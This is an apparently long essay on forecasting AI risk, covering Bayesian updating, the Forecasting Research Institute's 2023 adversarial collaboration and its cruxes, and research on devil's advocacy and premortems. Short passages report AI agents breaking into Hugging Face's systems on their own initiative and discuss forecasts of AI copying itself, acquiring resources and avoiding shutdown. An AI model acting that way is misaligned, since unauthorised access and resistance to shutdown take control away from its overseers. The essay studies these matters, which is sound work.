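0.05p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.02

Suppose a researcher records a 5% chance of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it isn't, and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. Their overall estimate is then 2%. If events later convince them that rapid progress is 60% likely, that estimate should rise to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 3.4%. Because they recorded their estimates before the alarming news arrived, they don't have to work out the size of the change while frightened. A sceptic can use the same calculation to check whether a colleague who jumps from 2% to 20% after a good month for AI has changed their mind about the pace of progress or something else.

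The real figures are medians from many people, who also considered possibilities between slow and rapid progress, so the panel as a whole may not believe 25%. No one can check the 1% and 5% yet. But by 2030 people will know roughly which kind of progress happened, and so will at least know which of their own numbers to use.

### When the wording decides the score

A forecast can be correct under the rules and still mislead readers about what the forecaster understood. In the summer of 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

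OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and that independent mathematicians used several programs to check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and in July had expected one in the 2040s. He adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates, but still well after 2026.

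Yet the experts' 10% for 2027 will almost certainly turn out too high. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed this rule and therefore gave 2027 only 2%, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He wasn't dismissing AI, since he gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", his Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's 0.01. Someone who looks only at those scores may conclude that the experts overestimated AI's progress in mathematics, when in fact it was faster than they imagined.

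Other forecasting questions fail in different ways. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for persuasion, but OpenAI abolished the category. The panel's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) asks when most panel members will agree that it exists, so the answers partly depend on what people will be willing to call AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, after the blogger titotal explained a mistake involving another question of this type. Even professionals have trouble writing sound questions, so a researcher writing a forecast alone should show it to someone who will look for loopholes.

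### Writing a usable record

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and that governments which intervene early make one less likely. She could write:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Claim | By 31 December 2027, the US, the UK or the EU will stop a company from releasing an AI model, on safety grounds |
| Probability | 29% |
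| What counts | A binding order that takes effect before the model's first public release |
| What doesn't | A company's own decision to delay, or an order that comes after release |
| Who decides | A named colleague who disagrees with her, using official documents |
| If it happens | Her estimate of catastrophe falls from 10% to about 7% |
| If it doesn't | Her estimate rises to about 11% |

The line about orders after release matters because, without it, the researcher and her colleague could argue for weeks about whether such an order counts. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute had just closed a survey with a similar question, and the order didn't count because the models had already been released.

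People usually leave out the last two entries. She gets them by estimating how likely an order is in each kind of future. Suppose she puts it at 20% if the world is heading for catastrophe and 30% if it isn't. The overall probability of an order is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.29. The likelihood ratio of an order is 20/30, so her odds of catastrophe go from 1 to 9 to 2 to 27, or about 7%. The likelihood ratio of no order is 80/70, which raises her probability of catastrophe to about 11%.

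Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two new estimates average back to 10%:

0.29 × 6.9% + 0.71 × 11.3% ≈ 10%

If one result would make a person who follows Bayes' rule more worried, the opposite result must make them less worried, even if only slightly. Someone who would read a government order as proof that the danger is acute, and the lack of one as proof that nobody is in control, will be unable to record in advance both a result that would make them more worried and one that would make them less worried. So will a sceptic who thinks each new AI success shows the technology is safely useful and each failure shows it is hype.

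A single recorded prediction is weak evidence about a person's judgement. The researcher needs dozens, on subjects that don't all depend on the same trend, and she has to keep the misses as well as the hits. Otherwise she is reporting selectively, as Goldacre found in medical journals, but with nobody else to point out the omissions.

### Valentine's date

In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggested that people on LessWrong should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". Valentine compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far.

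Valentine theorised that recording views in advance might be needed because people with old, unrecognised pain may express it by describing a terrifying world to each other, so their alarm keeps rising whatever happens outside. The post likens this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to climb forever. Valentine wasn't sure the theory was true and granted that the AI problem is real. The post also noted that if the events in *AI 2027* don't happen, its supporters could excuse the failure by saying that the warning worked.

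Valentine published a date 31 months ahead and asked others to help define the test. This was a fair way to raise a suspicion about other people's motives. Without a proposed test, it would have been just another diagnosis of those motives. But the test is too vague to hold anyone to its result, and Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today".

Valentine's post supports two readings of whether the proposal still applies after the events since then. AI has won Olympiad gold and proved the Riemann hypothesis, so somebody worried about AI can say that 2026 already feels nothing like June 2025 and the proposal has lapsed. But Valentine also describes the trigger as more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". On that wording, the same achievements count as increasing direness, no superintelligence has killed anyone, and the proposal applies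 in full.

The date was also wrong for most of the people it was meant for. The first reply said that most people with fairly short timelines expect the critical period in about 2032 to 2037, and called survival until 2028 "a terrible way to operationalize" slower progress. A quiet start to 2028 would be only weak evidence against such timelines. Suppose a reader gives the worried view a 50% chance of being right. If a quiet start has an 85% chance under that view and a 98% chance under the sceptical view, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.98 ≈ 0.87, and a quiet start should lower the reader's 50% only to about 46%. If the chance under the worried view were only 30%, as it might be for someone who took *AI 2027* literally, the 50% should fall to about 23%, and that person should change their mind in 2028.

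Valentine's theory about pain needs a different test, because people would sound more alarmed each year whether they were acting out old fears or AI was becoming more dangerous. To distinguish these explanations, one could ask the same people every six months how worried they are and compare their answers with forecasts they recorded earlier. If AI advanced more slowly than they had predicted and their estimates of doom still rose, something other than the evidence would be raising those estimates.

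In a binding version, each person would choose their own date. Someone who expects AI to take over most research by 2029 could name a measurement, the level they expect it to reach by then, and the probability of catastrophe they will adopt if it falls short. Sceptics need a date as well. Someone who was confident in July 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until the 2040s has already had a large surprise, and they can dismiss it unless they wrote down beforehand what such a surprise would mean.

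## Can adversarial collaboration settle disagreements about AI risk?

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean. If they instead record forecasts and choose tests separately, each may pick tests that the other thinks irrelevant. The method has narrowed some disputes in psychology. In the most thorough attempt to use it on AI risk, in 2023, the two sides hardly moved towards each other, but they learned a good deal about where they disagreed.

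### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he disliked how scientists usually argue in print. One scientist publishes a critique, another replies, the critic responds again, and neither concedes anything.

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces the first explicit example of adversarial collaboration to 1988. Gary Latham had found that people were as committed to a goal someone assigned them as to one they had helped set, while Miriam Erez had found that they were less committed to assigned goals. The two designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as the neutral party, and discovered that much of the difference came from the instructions. Latham's team had explained why the goal was reasonable, while Erez's had only announced it.

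In 2001 Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published a protocol for such projects. Its main steps are:

1. The two sides agree on what they disagree about.
2. They design a study that could tell their views apart. Each side says in advance which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect.
3. A neutral arbiter writes down these commitments, looks after the data and settles disputes about procedure.
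4. They publish the results together, whatever they are. If they still disagree about the meaning, each side adds its own comments.

The advance commitments matter because people are good at finding reasons to call an experiment unfair once they have seen an unwelcome result. Kahneman joked that scientists seem to gain 15 IQ points when they need to explain a result away.

### Happiness and consciousness

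Kahneman resolved one of his own disputes through adversarial collaboration. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the neutral party, and published their results in 2023. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so of people, but kept rising for everyone else. Most people had given the happy answer to the yes-or-no questions in Kahneman's survey, so it could measure degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Both sides accepted that they had missed something.

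A much larger project, published in Nature in 2025, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are connected, and in people the important connections are mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions before independent laboratories recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures.

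Each theory failed an important test. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw a picture, but they didn't. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the picture vanished, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. Some of each theory's other predictions succeeded, and neither camp gave up its theory. The dispute grew more bitter for a while. After the first results became public in 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

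The design of adversarial collaborations makes it easy to keep a theory after a failed prediction, so stubbornness isn't the only explanation. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a 2025 paper from another collaboration on consciousness, explains that every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment. A theory that wasn't built for that experiment needs extra assumptions to produce one, and its supporters may have little confidence in the result. The two sides can also compromise on a test that is peripheral to both theories. If the prediction then fails, supporters can reasonably give up an extra assumption before they give up the theory.

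In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations how the projects had gone. About a third reported that views had shifted, a quarter reported no shift, and the remaining 41% gave more complicated answers. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had caused part of the conflict. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought it produced better research. Serious quarrels were rare.

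These answers are probably too favourable. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The participants were also judging the quality of their own papers.

### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament hardly changed either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI, and others that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account of this second study, which later appeared in the journal Risk Analysis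 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended many of them.

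Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. The organisers and participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

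The larger dispute was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small movement may have had little to do with the collaboration. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a relevant topic, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

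Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor understanding of the other side, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations after that, and different worldviews.

The researchers found moderate evidence that the two groups understood each other's arguments. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists were similar. For example, both groups wrote that killing everyone is hard and that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the one the concerned group had listed first, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission was important because this argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

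### What a crux is worth

To test whether expectations up to 2030 explained the disagreement, the organisers needed to measure how good a crux was. An event that would terrify someone is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, because they will probably learn nothing from it.

Suppose a person gives catastrophe a 20% chance. They think a certain warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise their estimate to 34% if it did. As in the earlier example of a government order, their two possible estimates must average back to the one they hold now. Their estimate if the sign doesn't appear, x, therefore has to satisfy:

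0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × x = 20%

So x is 14%.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure the value of information. It uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. When a person's estimate moves from p to q, the improvement they expect in their log score on the main question is:

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A move from 20% to 34% is worth 0.0534, and a move from 20% to 14% is worth 0.0123. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of the crux:

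0.3 × 0.0534 + 0.7 × 0.0123 ≈ 0.025

If an infallible oracle told this person whether the catastrophe would happen, the answer would be worth 0.50, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. That would have been a good crux in this project, where the median concerned participant's best question scored 5.3% of the maximum and the median sceptic's best scored 9.5%.

The measure uses logarithms because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Even so, someone with a very low estimate can't expect to move far. A sceptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever moving to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

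### The best cruxes

Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. These are some of the results, with all the figures being medians:

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
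| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
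| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't average to a group's starting estimate the way one person's numbers should.

Of the questions resolving by 2030, each group thought the most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics that meant superforecasters, and for the concerned group it meant alignment researchers. The median sceptic wouldn't update at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. This may be reasonable rather than tribal, because if a forecaster you trust becomes alarmed, they have probably seen something that would alarm you too. But it means that if one group changed its mind, it couldn't expect the other to follow.

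The question about copying, resources and shutdown did most to bring the groups together. The organisers measured this by comparing all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking were two people they call Blake, a sceptic, and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
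| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging the pair's odds (with a geometric mean) gives the discovery a 22% chance. The expected gap afterwards is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That closes the gap by about 1 point in 23, or 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure gives 5.35%.

This average doesn't show that Blake and Yael would move further apart if the dangerous abilities appeared, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. They are likely to come closer only because the abilities probably won't appear by 2030, in which case Yael will become a little less worried. Yael doesn't expect the gap to narrow on average, since it is still 22.7 points in expectation using Yael's own 31.5% probability that the abilities will appear. Using Blake's 15%, it falls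 to 20.9. The expected 5% narrowing therefore comes entirely from Blake's belief that the abilities are less likely to appear than Yael thinks.

Bayes' rule limits what any crux can do. It implies that nobody can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, so each side of a disagreement can expect to converge only if it thinks the other will be surprised.

There are also reasons to distrust the numbers. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would change their estimates very little, yet several lowered theirs during the project because of growing political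 interest in AI.

### Which cruxes have resolved?

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the one about mathematics seems to have been answered already. It required AI to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Hilbert problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. As Williams reported, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. A panel from the funder still has to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI, but it almost certainly will.

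The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics' median forecast has the better Brier score, 0.64 against 0.81. This result may surprise people who expect sceptics to underestimate AI.

The participants also said in 2023 that such a result would hardly matter. It had no value of information for the median sceptic and very little for the median concerned participant. Anyone in either group who now treats the proof as a major reason to change their estimate is contradicting what they said then. They may have good reason, since they spent only ten minutes on the question. It also didn't distinguish a proof in 2026 from one in 2029, though the earlier proof would be stronger evidence of rapid progress.

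The question of whether AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown appears to be still open. A positive answer requires METR (called ARC Evals at the time) or a similar group to conclude that leading models can do all three in realistic conditions, and no group seems to have announced this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, they showed that they could gain unauthorised access, but not that they could copy themselves or resist shutdown. The question's wording may cause trouble later, because a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong announcement found it confusing and thought one version of the requirements would be far harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware.

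The same break-in could also matter for one of the sceptics' most informative questions, which is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it shows "power-seeking behavior". Hacking on its own initiative counts as such behaviour, so the break-in arguably qualifies. Whether the question resolves as "yes" then depends on what counts as disabling a system. If a company stops one run of a model, fixes the sandbox and starts again, a sceptic and a pessimist could each claim to have been right.

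### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups looked much less divided when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included AI causing extinction, AI halving the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
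| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are also medians, so the periods don't add up exactly to the totals.)

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that the last few tasks would be hard to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use the most powerful systems.

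The 40% and 30% are easy to overinterpret, because the two groups mean different disasters at different times. The concerned group gave a 12% chance to AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave it 0.02%. The sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group to people misusing AI in a way that badly reduced human well-being. Forecasts for the year 3000 are also hardly more than guesses, as many participants said.

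For this century, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe was more than a hundred times the sceptics', but its estimate of some major disaster was only about five times as high. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, since both were too high. So the two sides might agree on a safety measure without agreeing on a probability, although a measure as drastic as stopping AI development could still divide them.

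### Why didn't they converge?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't keep disagreeing about a probability if they start from the same beliefs, follow Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's estimates (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on). The participants did keep disagreeing, so they must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Perhaps they started from different beliefs, didn't trust each other to reason well, or weren't following the evidence.

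Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would go on living safely alongside something smarter.

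One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that trusting long theoretical arguments is a worldview only if people do it on other subjects too. If the concerned group trust such arguments only about AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, whatever they think of theories in general. The organisers could have tested this by asking both groups about an unrelated subject, such as a new disease or a financial crisis, and they list it as a question for future research. Koçak and colleagues' analysis of podcast arguments suggests a narrower explanation, because the speakers disagreed mostly about particular causes and forecasts.

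Motives other than finding the truth could also have contributed to the disagreement, a possibility Rosenberg and colleagues raise themselves. A reader argued that the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds. On this argument, they are among the most important people in history if they are right about AI, whereas a superforecaster could move from 0.1% to 2% and lose little. That seems fair, but superforecasters also have something to lose, namely their reputation for not getting carried away. The project didn't measure anyone's motives. The organisers noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may reflect their personalities but doesn't show who is right about AI.

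The way the organisers chose participants is enough to explain much of the result. They looked for people who disagreed strongly, and drew the sceptics from those whose forecasts were still below 1% in a tournament where they could already read the arguments for concern. Anyone easily persuaded by those arguments would have been less likely to qualify as a sceptic. Failing to persuade such people in another eight weeks of discussion is therefore weak evidence of how someone undecided would respond. The study also had only 22 participants, too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably.

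The study also had no comparison group. A better experiment would recruit people with a range of views, have half of them collaborate with an opponent, and give the other half the same reading to do alone. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% was larger or smaller than it would have been if they had only followed the news in the spring of 2023.

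Judging the project by a single probability may also be a mistake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, and illustrates the difference with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two don't, and you can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, but could be as high as 4/6. Reporting both numbers shows how much you don't know. A sceptic who says 0.1% may be thinking mostly about what the evidence has established, while a pessimist who says 25% may be thinking mostly about what it leaves open.

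This might make some arguments less heated, but it wouldn't have settled this one. The participants knew they were giving probabilities, and many were unusually practised at it. A government told "between 0.1% and 25%" would still have to decide what to do.

### Counting new insight as success

McQueen, a philosopher, and Müller, a physicist, had each spent years criticising a theory that the other had helped to develop. They propose a different standard for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. They count a collaboration as successful if it produces an insight well beyond what anyone has published, even if nobody changes sides. One person advocates a theory and the other criticises it.

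Suppose a pessimist defends the theory that an AI trained to seem friendly will probably have other aims, and a sceptic criticises it. They would go through five steps:

1. They identify the theory's weak points, and agree on what sort of argument or evidence would shift either of them.
2. The sceptic builds the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practises defending it, perhaps by giving a talk. The pessimist corrects any mistakes.
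3. The sceptic develops objections, and the pessimist checks that they apply to the theory as it really is.
4. The pessimist answers using only ideas that supporters of the theory have already published. If the answers are easy, the two go back to the third step and look for better objections.
5. They stop when one of them makes a concession. Either the pessimist admits that the theory needs a new idea or a revision, or the sceptic admits that the objection fails because of an argument that is new and not obvious.

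They could then swap roles and examine the sceptic's theory that ordinary engineering will keep AI under control.

Participants in the 2023 project did some of this by summarising each other's views on calls, and both groups could list the other's main arguments. But listing an argument takes much less understanding than defending it in front of someone who believes it. The organisers also kept returning to forecasts that would resolve by 2030, which suited the sceptics' way of thinking better than the concerned group's. The 2026 template would require a sceptic to find the exact step where the theory of dangerous goals depends on something its supporters haven't supplied.

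So far, the evidence that the template works comes from its inventors, McQueen and Müller. In one of their two projects, with Ian Durham as a neutral mediator, they examined McQueen's proposal that consciousness plays a part in quantum physics. They found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms in its equations, a definite result that a critic writing alone might have missed. But they chose to work together, and they judged for themselves whether their insights were new. They also had a reason to find something new, because they could publish only if they did.

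The presenter Liv Boeree calls her looser version of adversarial collaboration an "anti-debate". She had the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball argue about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. They then had to make the best case for each other's views, attack their own, and look for a solution neither had proposed. This takes an afternoon instead of several years, but nobody checks the arguments as carefully, and Boeree calls the format experimental.

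A collaboration can also produce new insight without making either person's estimate more accurate. Suppose both people give the pessimist's theory a 40% chance of being true, then discover that it depends on an assumption neither had noticed. If they think the assumption has a 70% chance of holding when the rest of the theory is true, they should lower their estimate to 28%. Under the template, the collaboration could count as a success even if both stayed at 40%. They can guard against this by writing down their probabilities before they start and again after each concession, and explaining any that don't change.

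## Do red teams and devil's advocates improve decisions?

An adversarial collaboration needs an opponent willing to spend weeks or months on it. Organisations usually want something quicker, so they ask staff or hire outsiders to attack a plan, an estimate or an argument before anyone relies on it. These procedures tend to produce more objections and lower people's confidence. Few researchers have checked whether they also make the final judgements more accurate. The most tested procedure, which comes from intelligence work, did not improve accuracy.

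### The assigned devil's advocate

In the version of devil's advocacy that management researchers test, a group settles on a plan and writes down the assumptions behind it. One member, or a small subgroup, then criticises the plan without having to offer an alternative. The group revises the plan and the critic criticises it again, until both can accept the result. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, the critics build a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate.

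In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy did better than an expert's unchallenged recommendation, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized the research in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* and reported that both methods improved decisions. Some of the experiments measured the accuracy of people's predictions, while others had judges rate the quality of a business plan.

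Beating an expert's unquestioned recommendation doesn't show that a method is better than ordinary discussion, which might also improve on the recommendation. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared groups of middle managers working on strategy cases. Some used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, and others talked until they agreed. The groups using either method made better decisions than the consensus groups, as MBA students had in a similar experiment three years earlier. However, the students in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to go on working together. Judges again rated the quality of the decisions, since nobody carried out the plans.

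The extra criticism also takes time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro ran an experiment with 25 groups for *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They found that groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to make their plans.

### Why pretending is weaker

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that a person playing a part has less effect than a person who means what they say. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation an injured person should get, and saw arguments that the researchers had written beforehand and attributed to three other people. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a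 high sum. The dissenter's arguments were word for word the same for everyone who saw them, but some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held. A sincere dissenter was better at getting people to think in new directions.

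In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the devil's advocate more effective by varying what group members knew about the advocate's real opinion. Members of some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, others knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and the rest didn't know what the advocate thought. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of these groups.

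Bang and Frith suggest that role-players persuade less because they argue with less confidence. That may be true in a meeting, but it can't explain the compensation experiment, where the words stayed the same and only the listeners' beliefs about the speaker changed. Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist article *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

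Her experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not accuracy. German psychologists came closer to measuring accuracy in 2006, when they asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only if they pooled it. Groups that began in agreement on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best one more often, even if no member had favoured that candidate at the start.

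A team that expects human-level AI by 2029 should therefore try to invite somebody who doesn't before asking a believer to play the sceptic. Schwenk's results suggest that a role-player is still better than no critic if the team can't find a real sceptic. Both kinds of critic should be civil, given how people reacted to insulting arguments in Velez and Liu's experiments.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would usually be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses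 it to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's success stories, a team member on a military project said nothing until the premortem, then revealed that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers knew a shortcut and put it in. There was no comparison team, so we can't tell whether an ordinary review would have brought out the same problem.

In *The premortem*, Collins found that the research on premortems was thin and that one famous result had been misquoted. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington reported that people who imagine an event as certain give about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagine it as possible. Klein's article misreported this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but the researchers had counted the reasons without checking whether they were good.

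Later experiments measured several different things:

| People | Compared with | Measured | Result of the premortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 students assessing a flu lockdown plan | Listing pros and cons, or only cons | Confidence | Fell about twice as far |
| 53 students assessing a plan for a computer security breach | Imagining success, or an unrelated task | Confidence | Fell further |
| 101 programme managers and engineers, in teams | Brainstorming | Quality of the risks they found | More risks that experts rated creative and plausible |
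| 2,345 people predicting sports results or their own performance | Imagining success, imagining an unspecified outcome, or no exercise | Confidence, explanations and action | Less confidence, more blaming of luck, no more action |
| 52 army cadets, in teams, on field exercises | The usual military review of a plan | Performance | Fewer fouls, no extra time |

The engineers' task came from a real project to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Premortem teams were better at finding the dangers that the original planners had missed, and this was the closest any of these experiments came to comparing predicted risks with what happened. The cadets' result is also encouraging because fouls measure performance rather than opinion.

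In the experiment with 53 students, reported in *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also compared groups with individuals and found no difference in how far confidence fell. So doing a premortem alone may lower a researcher's confidence about as much as doing one in a group.

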